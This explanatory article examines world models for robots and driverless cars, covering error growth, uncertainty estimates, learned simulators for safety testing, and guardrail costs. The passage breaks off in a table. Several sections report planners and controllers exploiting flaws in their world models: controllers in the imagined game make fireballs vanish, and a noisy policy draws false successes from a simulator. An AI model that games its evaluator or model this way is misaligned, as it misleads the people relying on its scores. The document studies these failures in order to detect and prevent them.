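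Errors in video models seem to grow more slowly than in the worst case. In *Nano World Models* (2026), the error in generated footage of a shooting game rose gradually over a 50-frame rollout, and more denoising steps reduced it throughout. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) tested a method called ReCAP on three sets of robot data. After 64 frames, its error was 12% to 33% lower than that of a model using its full context. But both papers measured how different the images looked, and a video can look nearly right while getting the physical outcome wrong, such as which side of a table a cup falls off.

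### When a new observation comes too late

A robot that looks again every five steps replaces its accumulated error with its sensors' error. If L is 1.1, its prediction of the cup's position would be off by at most about 6 centimetres, plus the effect of sensor error, no matter how long the job lasted.

Some designs also avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a world model that predicts a series of states in one pass. It uses this model to train a policy that proposes a series of actions, but the robot carries out only the first before observing again. The later predictions can still be wrong, but the model doesn't take its own mistakes as input.

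Looking again helps only if there is still time to act. The cup in the earlier example is 20 centimetres from the edge and sliding at one metre per second. A robot whose model uses a friction coefficient of 0.3 predicts that the cup will stop in time and leaves it alone. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the cup reaches the edge in about 0.27 seconds. After 0.15 seconds, roughly the time DreamZero needs for one update, the cup is only about 1 centimetre ahead of its predicted position. The robot would have to detect that difference and move its hand in the remaining 0.12 seconds.

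Shorter rollouts leave less room for errors to grow, but they also limit how far ahead a planner can look. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a five-step rollout reliably guided a robot only towards targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend this range. Even a planner that used the real simulator, and so made no prediction errors, succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away but only 41% with targets twenty steps away. A designer therefore has to choose between long rollouts that may be wrong and short ones that may not look far enough ahead, unless another part of the system supplies nearby subgoals, as the upper levels of H-JEPA do.

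### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally worthless. The world model's estimate of each plan's value contains a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on average that plan appears about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans the figure is about 1.5, and with a million it is about 4.9. The overestimate grows because the planner has more errors to choose from, even though the model is equally accurate in each search.

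This alone doesn't make searching harmful. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of ten plans is then about 1.1 standard deviations above average in true value, and the best-looking of 1,000 is about 2.3 above. The larger search finds a better plan, though that plan falls further short of its predicted value.

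That reassuring result holds only if the errors are equally large everywhere. A learned model is usually least accurate in situations unlike its training data. A thorough search can reach those situations, so more searching can make the chosen plan worse.

### Training in an imagined game

The best-known example of model exploitation comes from the shooting game in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on recordings of random play, trained the controller only inside that model, and then tested the controller in the real game.

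In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller received the world model's internal memory as input, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a setting called *temperature*. At 1, the model draws each prediction from the probabilities it has learned. Lower values make the predictions nearly deterministic, and higher values make them more random.

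| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost the whole imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from, and the result isn't purely a case of exploitation.

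Most of the improvement came from raising the temperature to 1.00, which only restored the uncertainty the model had already learned, although people often summarize the experiment as showing that added noise prevents exploitation. Extra noise at 1.15 improved scores further, but at 1.30 the game became too hard to learn well. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower than the one trained at 1.15, but its scores varied much less from game to game, so it was more predictable.

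The imagined scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, but the real scores peaked at a temperature of 1.15, so only tests in the real game could identify the best setting. With a physical robot, such tests may be slow or dangerous.

### Longer searches, worse plans

A November 2026 study shows that the problem also occurs in later models and after training. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three released latent world models. A typical planner ran the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2 also uses, for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences. After every round, the researchers carried out its current plan in a simulator.

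On a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept improving. Exploitation was common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

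The researchers traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model had learned both rates, and the search exploited the conflict by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82%. The model's ordinary test error had looked normal, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the fault.

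Replanning can also hide this weakness. The standard test on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorate, then lets the agent observe and plan again. The success rate under these rules was 88% by the second plan.

Tian and colleagues also propose a fix. An inverse-dynamics network infers the movement between predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match that movement. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. With replanning, it raised the success rate at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm from 70% to 81%. It did not significantly improve the six planners that were already sound, and the tests used no physical robot.

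*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a better model generally can't rule out exploitation altogether. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When a machine can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equally good. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

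The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but a planner may never encounter it, and it may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also derives a *safe horizon*, within which large reversals cannot occur. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is:

horizon < √(ε / δ)

- ε is the largest reversal the designer is willing to tolerate.
- δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes in any single step.

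With δ at 1% and ε equal to one step's full reward, the safe horizon is about ten steps. Doubling it requires a model with a quarter of the error. The proof assumes a finite number of states, so the formula doesn't directly apply to a robot with a camera, but it shows how quickly the required accuracy rises as a machine plans further ahead.

### A catalogue of faults

A planner can lead itself into unfamiliar situations, and the world supplies others. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, sorted the resulting faults into categories. The October 2025 review tested six models that generate driving or robot scenes: Panacea, Vista, MagicDriveDiT, This&That, Open-Sora Plan and an early version of Cosmos. It looked for:

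- blurred or deformed objects
- objects that appear, vanish or change between frames
- breaches of traffic rules
- breaches of physics, such as floating traffic lights
- scenes that don't match the instructions

AI judges gave the models average scores of 2.3 to 2.7 out of 4. The models scored lowest on keeping objects consistent between frames, at 1.8 to 2.2. Baraldi and colleagues note that human judgement would be more reliable.

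The review also tested six systems that control robots or vehicles. For robots, it added a category for bad grasps, such as closing the gripper before the arm is in position.

| System and instructions | Moved the right object | Grasped it | Put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, existing | 47.9% | 46.5% | 16.0% |
| Octo, new | 16% | 9.3% | 0% |
| RT-1-X, existing | 16.5% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
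| RT-1-X, new | 29.3% | 14.7% | 4% |
| RoboGen, existing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| RoboGen, new | 100% | 14% | 71% |

RoboGen also broke physical constraints in 45.5% of its tasks, compared with 5% for each of the other two. It attempted only 11 tasks, so its percentages are very rough. For the three driving systems, MILE, CTG++ and LCTGen, the review gives examples instead of rates. In one, a car controlled by MILE ran into another that MILE also controlled.

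These rates are poor evidence about world models in late 2026. All the systems are old, and Octo and RT-1-X are policies that output actions without predicting the results. The effect of the unfamiliar instructions was also inconsistent, since Octo did worse on them and RT-1-X did better. The categories are less dated than the rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still lists objects that appear, vanish or deform among the main obstacles to using video models where safety matters.

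Rare events are harder to catalogue because a test may never produce them. Suppose a cup's handle snaps on average once in 10,000 lifts. A training set of 10,000 independent lifts has a 37% chance of containing no snapped handle, and so does a test set of the same size. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events, including safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training set.

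### Estimating uncertainty

A robot could act more cautiously if it had a warning that a prediction was unreliable. One way to produce a warning is to train an *ensemble*, several models that differ in their starting parameters or training samples. For a state z and action a, their disagreement is:

u(z, a) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(z, a) − f̄(z, a) ‖²

Here M is the number of models, fᵢ is the prediction of model i, and f̄ is the average prediction. If five models predict that a cup will stop after 16 to 18 centimetres, u is small. If their predictions range from 10 to 30 centimetres, u is large, and the situation is probably unlike the training data. A planner can subtract a multiple of u from each plan's score so that it favours situations similar to the training data.

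Disagreement between models is different from randomness in the outcome. If a cup is balanced so that it falls half the time, five good models would all predict a 50% chance of it falling. Ensembles mainly detect a lack of relevant data, while each model's own probabilities describe outcomes that are uncertain even with plenty of data.

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39% to 61% by penalizing disagreement among five predictors, but their own check reached 76%. The ensemble probably did worse because all five predictors had learned from the same faulty positions. A hidden crack in a cup's handle causes a similar problem, because the image looks familiar and the models all predict that the handle will hold.

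Ensembles also take a lot of computation for video generators with billions of parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called C3 that takes less. It adds a smaller network that takes the generator's internal activity as input and outputs a confidence q for each small part of the predicted latent code, which is the estimated probability that the part will be within a chosen distance of the true value. A decoder turns these confidence values into a coloured map of the doubtful areas in each frame.

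One version of C3 trains this network with the *Brier score*, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the prediction was close enough and 0 if it wasn't. The average score is lowest when the network's confidence matches how often the predictions are right. If predictions of some type are right 70% of the time, an output of 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while an output of 1 gives 0.30.

A model is *calibrated* if the predictions it rates at 70% turn out right about 70% of the time. Mei, Yin and colleagues report that C3 was neither overconfident nor underconfident on held-out robot recordings, and that it detected unfamiliar conditions and actions in tests with a real robot arm. This is encouraging, but calibration is an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in one object. For example, a model that is 99% confident about each of a frame's 900 patches is perfectly calibrated if it is right about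 891 of them. If five patches show the cup, the nine errors could include all five.

Calibration on recorded actions may also fail for actions that a search has selected. Tian and colleagues tested how well different scores separated failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The world model's own predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task, and the best measure of how unusual the predicted future looked reached only 0.56 and 0.63. The search had already favoured plans whose predicted futures looked normal, which left these measures little to detect. C3 wasn't part of this test and should be tested in a similar way before a planner relies on it.

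### Does looking ahead make behaviour more predictable?

There is a good argument that prediction should make a machine less surprising. A purely reactive policy may do almost anything in an unfamiliar kitchen, because it chooses movements without predicting their results. A planner keeps pursuing the same goal and can reject a movement that it predicts would knock over a glass. An engineer can also examine the sequence of predictions behind its choice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues on these grounds that world models offer a more structured route to transparency than black-box policies, though it accepts that neural networks remain hard to interpret.

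Ha and Schmidhuber's other experiment, which used a car-racing game, supports the claim. A controller that received only the code for the current image scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled on sharp corners. A slightly larger version scored 788 ± 141. When the original controller also received the world model's memory, which encodes what is likely to come next, it scored 906 ± 21, reducing its spread by more than 90%.

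However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foresight. A memory of earlier images shows how fast the car is moving, which a single image doesn't, so a reactive policy with a memory might have improved too. The controller also used the world model only as a source of information and never searched through possible futures, so it couldn't choose a plan that looked good only because the model was wrong.

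When a robot chooses its actions by search, its goal is easier to predict than its movements. If the world model is accurate, an observer can expect the cup to end up in the sink without knowing which route the hand will take. A tiny change in the camera image can change which of two nearly equal routes scores higher, so the robot may pass to the left of a kettle one day and to the right the next. For someone standing beside the kettle, the hand's path may matter more than where the cup ends up. A policy that imitates people tends to repeat the movements in its recordings, at least in familiar settings.

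Combining the two approaches can limit the surprises. In WARP-JEPA, for example, networks that partly imitate recorded actions propose plans, and the world model chooses among them. But a robot that works this way is less likely to find a good solution that nobody has demonstrated.

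## Can a learned simulator show that a machine is safe to deploy?

If nobody can foresee exactly when a robot will fail, developers have to measure how often it does, and that takes many trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites OpenVLA, whose developers put 100 hours of human work into 2,500 trials. Someone has to watch the robot, score each attempt and reset the objects, which never end up in exactly the same place. Other trials are too dangerous to run, such as testing whether a robot will put plastic on a hot stove or leave broken glass on the floor.

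The worst cases are also rare. US drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of those crashes involve a tree, according to figures from Wayve, a British developer of driving software, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International. That is one tree collision in about 836 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered a third of that distance by June 2026, but a simulator can produce such a scene on demand.

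### One simulated test

A learned simulator can start from a photograph, with no need for hand-built digital objects:

1. A camera photographs a real scene, such as a cup beside a sink.
2. The policy takes in the photograph and the instruction, and outputs a movement.
3. The world model takes in the image and the movement, and generates the next image.
4. The policy responds to the generated image with its next movement. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out.
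5. A person or another AI model watches the clip and scores it 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The predicted success rate is the average score over many clips. It can be wrong because of the world model or the judge.

In WorldGym, a test suite of this kind, the judge is a language model that sees only the first, middle and last frames of each clip. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reran the suite with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and kept the three-frame format. If the robot knocked a glass off the table between two of those frames, the judge might still record a success. Such a score measures whether the robot finished the job, which is only part of working safely.

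### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind tested this method against real robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings until it could predict the views from four cameras for a given series of robot poses. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the clips. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

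The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Choromanski and colleagues plot this gap without summarizing it in a single number. They measure ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this takes the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages these differences. An invented example shows how a good ranking can coexist with poor predictions:

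| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 20% |

The simulator ranks A and B in the wrong order, though their real success rates differ by 0.10, but ranks C correctly. The violation is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07, where 0 is perfect. The correlation between real and predicted rates is 0.93. Both figures look good, even though the simulator underestimates every success rate by 15 to 30 percentage points.

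The researchers also used an image editor to add to the scenes a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, such as a blue teacup. They then built the same scenes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect the best policy least and the unfamiliar objects most. For this policy, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though with so few kinds of change to compare, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. One cause of failure seen in the clips was that the policy often went for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

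Finally, the researchers searched for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into the scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same things when the researchers set up these scenes with real props.

The simulator still modeled contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs.

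### A policy that fools the simulator

The Veo study compared versions of one policy. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) included some much worse policies in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, an early version of the WorldGym paper. For part of the work, they used LIBERO, a conventional simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. They trained their world model partly on recordings of OpenVLA in LIBERO, then tested OpenVLA and versions of it with random noise added to the movements.

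| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| A little noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model correctly ranked the four groups of tasks and the three noisy policies. But it wrongly predicted that the normal policy, OpenVLA, would do worse than the policy with a little noise. In a simple average of the first four rows, OpenVLA succeeded about 67% of the time, and the world model predicted 42%. The policy with a little noise succeeded 9% of the time, and the world model predicted 50%. These predictions have large margins of error, but a useful test should have detected a real difference of nearly 60 points.

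Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model is more likely to predict a false success when the movements are unlike its training data. False successes are the worse error for safety, because unfamiliar policies need testing most. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

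Rankings have since improved. The final *WorldGym* paper (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with results from real robots and found a correlation of 0.78, according to PaperNotes' *WorldGym*. In 2026, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reported a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results, after 4,188 simulated trials of eight policies. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.986 in a similar comparison and notes that the study tested rankings, not absolute success rates.

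Ma and colleagues studied what makes a world model good at this job. They chained 324,000 simulated segments into full episodes and compared them with real runs. Following the robot's movements faithfully over a long rollout mattered more than producing realistic pictures. This agrees with earlier evidence that visual quality is a poor guide to how useful a world model is for planning.

### Simulators for driverless cars

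In February, Waymo (2026) announced a driving simulator that builds on Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar (laser measurements of distance). One example follows a recorded drive, then switches to generated images as another vehicle approaches in the wrong direction. Another version can simulate longer scenes with much less computation. Waymo describes simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to safety.

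A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators were limited by the road data a company had collected, while the new one can simulate situations the fleet has never observed. This is the main attraction of a learned simulator, but it also makes the results hard to check, because Waymo has no recordings of its own to compare with the simulations of those situations.

Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) lets engineers specify the car's own motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout, and generates matching video for several cameras. Its successor, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025 and is mainly intended for evaluating driving software, according to James (2025). EVMagz reports that early internal tests showed closer agreement with real driving. It also reports that, when GAIA-3 launched, Wayve and the University of Warwick were still investigating whether such simulators can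 support formal safety evaluation, in a project called DriveSafeSim funded by the British government.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

A developer choosing between two policies only needs to know which is better, and learned simulators are now often good at that. To find dangerous behaviour, the developer needs a simulator that predicts at least some failures that also happen on a real robot. A false alarm wastes one check on the robot, so even a flawed simulator can help, as the laptop and scissors examples showed. But those examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how many dangers the simulator missed. Certifying that a robot is safe is much harder, because it requires an accurate failure rate.

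Suppose a robot puts a cup in a sink 3,000 times in a simulator without a single failure. If its failure rate there is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

So the robot probably fails less than once in 1,000 simulated jobs, provided that the trials are independent and represent the jobs it will do. To turn this into a claim about a real kitchen, let m be the share of real jobs that fail although the simulated version succeeds. Every real failure either shows up in the simulation or doesn't, so:

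real failure rate ≤ p + m

The 3,000 trials provide no information about m. If 2% of the real cups are wet, the robot drops half of those, and the world model always shows a firm grip, then m is 1%, and the real failure rate is at least ten times the limit that the simulated trials seemed to establish. Three million simulated trials would reduce the limit on p to one in a million but leave m at 1%.

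Measuring m takes real trials, each matched with a simulation of the same scene. After 60 pairs in which the simulator missed no failures, m could still be as high as 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs. But 3,000 real trials without a failure would establish a limit of 0.1% on the machine's failure rate directly, without the simulator. At OpenVLA's pace, those trials would take 120 hours of human work. Establishing a limit of one failure in a million jobs would take 120,000 hours, so developers would like to do more of the testing in simulation.

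### Correcting a simulator with real trials

When the goal is to estimate an average score, a few real trials can make simulated ones more useful. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n scenes both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. The simplest version of their estimate is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

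Here f is a simulated score and Y is the real score for the same scene. If the extra simulations average 60%, and the real robot does 12 points better than its simulated copy on the matched scenes, the estimate is 72%. The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wider.

Badithela and colleagues tried this with a conventional physics simulator, a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, a VLA, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. Simulated scores distinguished the hard position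 from the easy ones but didn't predict the smaller differences that remained.

These savings are useful, but they don't bring certification much closer. In the best case, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from about 19 points to 16, which is still too wide to distinguish a robot that fails once in 1,000 jobs from one that fails once in 50.

### When training and testing share an error

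In their July 2026 Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that a faulty learned simulator can do much more damage than a faulty test of one robot, because every system that trains in the simulator and every certificate that relies on it inherits the error "silently, at scale". Their example is a world model that understates how easily a car skids in the rain. A car that trains in this model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if it is tested in the same model.

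Similarly, Ha and Schmidhuber had already found controllers that did well only in the imagined version of their shooting game. Testing in a different simulator would catch the error only if the two simulators didn't share it, which is hard to ensure when both have learned from similar video.

Not every simulator error is dangerous. A mistake about how cars skid doesn't matter for a warehouse robot. A simulator that is too pessimistic, like the one based on Veo, tends to make developers reject good policies. But the WorldGym experiments found both optimistic and pessimistic errors, so a developer can't assume that a simulator errs on the side of caution.

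Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use, and they want rigorous field tests to continue. The newer ranking results don't overturn this conclusion, because they mostly average over ordinary tasks. A world model could score well on them and still get rare accidents wrong.

### Valid for what?

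Conventional simulators are imperfect too. According to Mei and colleagues, physics engines simplify the laws of physics to make computation feasible, and struggle with objects that bend or stretch. Badithela and colleagues' results show that a conventional simulator can be informative about one set of trials and useless for another. Engineers can still rely on an imperfect simulator if they check that it works for a stated purpose, and a learned simulator could meet the same standard.

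This is a good reply, and the Stanford brief largely agrees with it, since its test is whether a learned environment is "valid for its intended use". For example, a developer might claim that a simulator predicts how often a certain robot drops dry mugs in a well-lit kitchen, to within three percentage points. Real trials can test that claim, but they wouldn't justify using the simulator for wet mugs or for a robot with a different hand.

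But learned simulators are harder to validate. Wang and colleagues found that they still fall short of conventional simulators in guaranteeing that physical laws hold and in reproducing long simulations, and that the same action can have different visible results at different times. A physics engine applies the same equation at every friction coefficient, so successful checks at 0.3 and 0.6 give an engineer some reason to trust it at 0.45. A video model may instead copy the nearest training example, which would make the same two checks weaker evidence about 0.45.

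Giving the learned model less to do can reduce the problem. In a driving system called OmniDreams, a world model generates what the car's sensors would detect, while other software in the AlpaSim simulator calculates the traffic and physics. Engineers can then check how the cars move separately from how they look.

### Stating the conditions for safety

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), by researchers at the University of York, proposes a different kind of world model for safety work. It distinguishes prediction from *safety assurance*, the process of building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe where people intend to use it. A predictive model may learn that crashes are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer also needs to know how the risk changes if visibility drops during a journey or a sensor gets worse, and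 at what point the car should stop driving. Most world models don't represent such limits explicitly.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) proposes a model that sets out the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and a program can check. The model combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links. Engineers would use it to trace hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in operation.

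The rain example shows how this might work. Rain lowers the friction μ between tyre and road, and lower friction lengthens the braking distance. Suppose the safety rule is that a car must be able to stop within the distance d that it can see. Ignoring reaction time, its highest safe speed is:

v = √(2μgd)

If a car can see 25 metres ahead, the highest speed from which it can brake to a stop within that distance is about 67 kilometres an hour on a dry road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, and 50 on a wet road with μ at 0.4. A monitor that estimated friction and visibility could slow the car to this limit, whatever its driving policy had learned. An engineer could also use the braking-distance equation to check whether a learned simulator models skidding correctly.

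So far, Zou and colleagues have illustrated their method with driving examples, concentrating on hazard analysis and safety requirements. This work comes well before a trial that could show the method prevents accidents. The method also depends on engineers including the right causes. If the model includes rain but not wet leaves, the monitor may let the car drive too fast over them.

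## Does an explicit world model make a machine easier to constrain and inspect?

A monitor that limits a car's speed is separate from the driving policy, so it works regardless of what the policy has learned. A planner with a world model can similarly check its own plans, for example by rejecting any that it predicts would spill coffee on someone.

### Guardrail costs

Yann LeCun has built this kind of check into his proposed design for AI. Slides from one of his talks include a module that calculates the machine's "discomfort" in each predicted state (LeCun, 2022). One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, and another learns to predict future costs. LeCun (2023) divided the costs into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The planner looks for actions that minimize all of these costs.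 LeCun (2024) wanted machines to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", meaning that safety should not depend on further training to improve their behaviour.

A planner that simply adds up its costs can still trade safety for speed. Suppose a robot has three ways to deal with a cup of hot coffee:

| Plan | Task score | Predicted chance of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it past a child | 10 | 20% |
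| Carry it round the table | 8 | 1% |
| Leave it where it is | 0 | 0% |

If the penalty for a spill is 5 points, the first plan scores 10 − 1 = 9 and beats the second, which scores 7.95. The robot goes round the table only if the penalty is more than about 10.5 points. A rule that the chance of a spill must stay below 5% excludes the first plan, whatever its task score.

In symbols, the rule is:

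maximize J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ b

- π is the policy or plan.
- J^R is the total reward that the world model predicts, averaged over possible futures.
- J^C is the predicted total harm, averaged in the same way.
- b is the limit on harm.

Programs often solve such problems in *Lagrangian* form, which gives harm an adjustable price λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J^R(π) − λ(J^C(π) − b)

If a plan's harm J^C exceeds the limit b, raising the penalty weight λ can lower the plan's score without bound. If the plan stays within the limit, its score is lowest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward. An exact solution therefore obeys the limit. In practice, a training program raises λ gradually while harm is too high, so the machine can break the limit during training.

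The limit also applies to an average, so with b at 0.05 spills per trip, the robot can spill coffee on one trip in 20 and still meet it. A designer can set b close to zero, but then the only acceptable plan may be to leave the cup alone.

### An early test in simulation

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added predictions of harm to DreamerV3, which trains a policy on imagined rollouts. They tested the modified system in simulated robots on tasks such as reaching a target or pushing a box without hitting other objects. A robot that never moves has no collisions, so success requires both high reward and few collisions.

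One version of SafeDreamer uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on 15-step rollouts. After two million training steps on five camera-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with the same aim, and its score for safety violations was 94.3% lower. On two of the tasks, SafeDreamer matched the reward of the ordinary DreamerV3 with almost no safety violations.

Another version searches for a plan before each action. If enough candidate plans meet the limit, it ranks those plans by reward. Otherwise it favours whichever candidates have the least predicted harm, so the robot still acts when it has found no acceptable plan. A designer who wants a strict guardrail would have to make the robot stop instead, but stopping can be unsafe too, for example when the robot is holding a kettle.

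The size of the world model's latent code and the model's training to reconstruct images both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce harm. But even with accurate predictions from the real simulator, a comparison planner still struggled among moving obstacles, because it planned only a short way ahead and had no estimate of the harm that might come later.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn to stay within a limit without giving up much reward, but only in simple simulations. The simulator reported every collision, whereas in a kitchen someone has to define harm and provide examples of it. Each task was also tested in only 50 episodes, ten in each of five runs. Even if none of them had included a collision, the true rate could plausibly be 6% of episodes.

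### When the prediction is wrong

A guardrail cost penalizes only the harm that the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts a firm grip on a wet cup, the plan passes the check and the robot drops the cup.

Searching over many plans makes this worse. Suppose a planner considers 300 plans that are faster than the safe route but break the limit, and the world model has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each one. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The planner will then prefer that plan because it is faster. This is called model exploitation, and the guardrail can't prevent it because it relies on the same faulty predictions.

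Penalties during training can't guarantee that no rollout will break a limit, so Chu and colleagues recommend enforcing hard limits while the machine is running, for example with a separate collision checker. A checker that uses measured distances can stop the arm even if the world model mispredicts where the arm will go, but it won't detect that the coffee is about to spill.

A guardrail with a fixed cost function may still behave differently over time if it takes latent codes as input, because further training of the encoder can change what those codes mean. A code that once stood for a hand near a face might later stand for something else. Engineers could freeze the encoder or give the guardrail its own sensors, but either choice limits what the guardrail can learn to recognize.

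One critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but argues that this would first require solving a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost module. A fixed cost for contact force is fairly easy to write because a sensor can measure the force, but nobody has a comparable sensor for whether a person is being harmed.

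### Guaranteed safe AI

A planner checks only the plans that its search finds. A mathematical proof could cover every action the machine might take. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building such proofs from three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the machine's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
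- A *verifier* proves that the machine meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Some useful proofs don't need a world model. Engineers can prove that a kitchen robot's software never commands a grip force above 20 newtons, even if they know nothing about the kitchen. But to prove that the robot won't burn anyone with hot coffee, they need a model of how its movements affect the coffee and the people nearby.

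Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The comparison supports the value of theory, though better materials probably helped too.

The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide:

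| Part | A low grade | A higher grade | The top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
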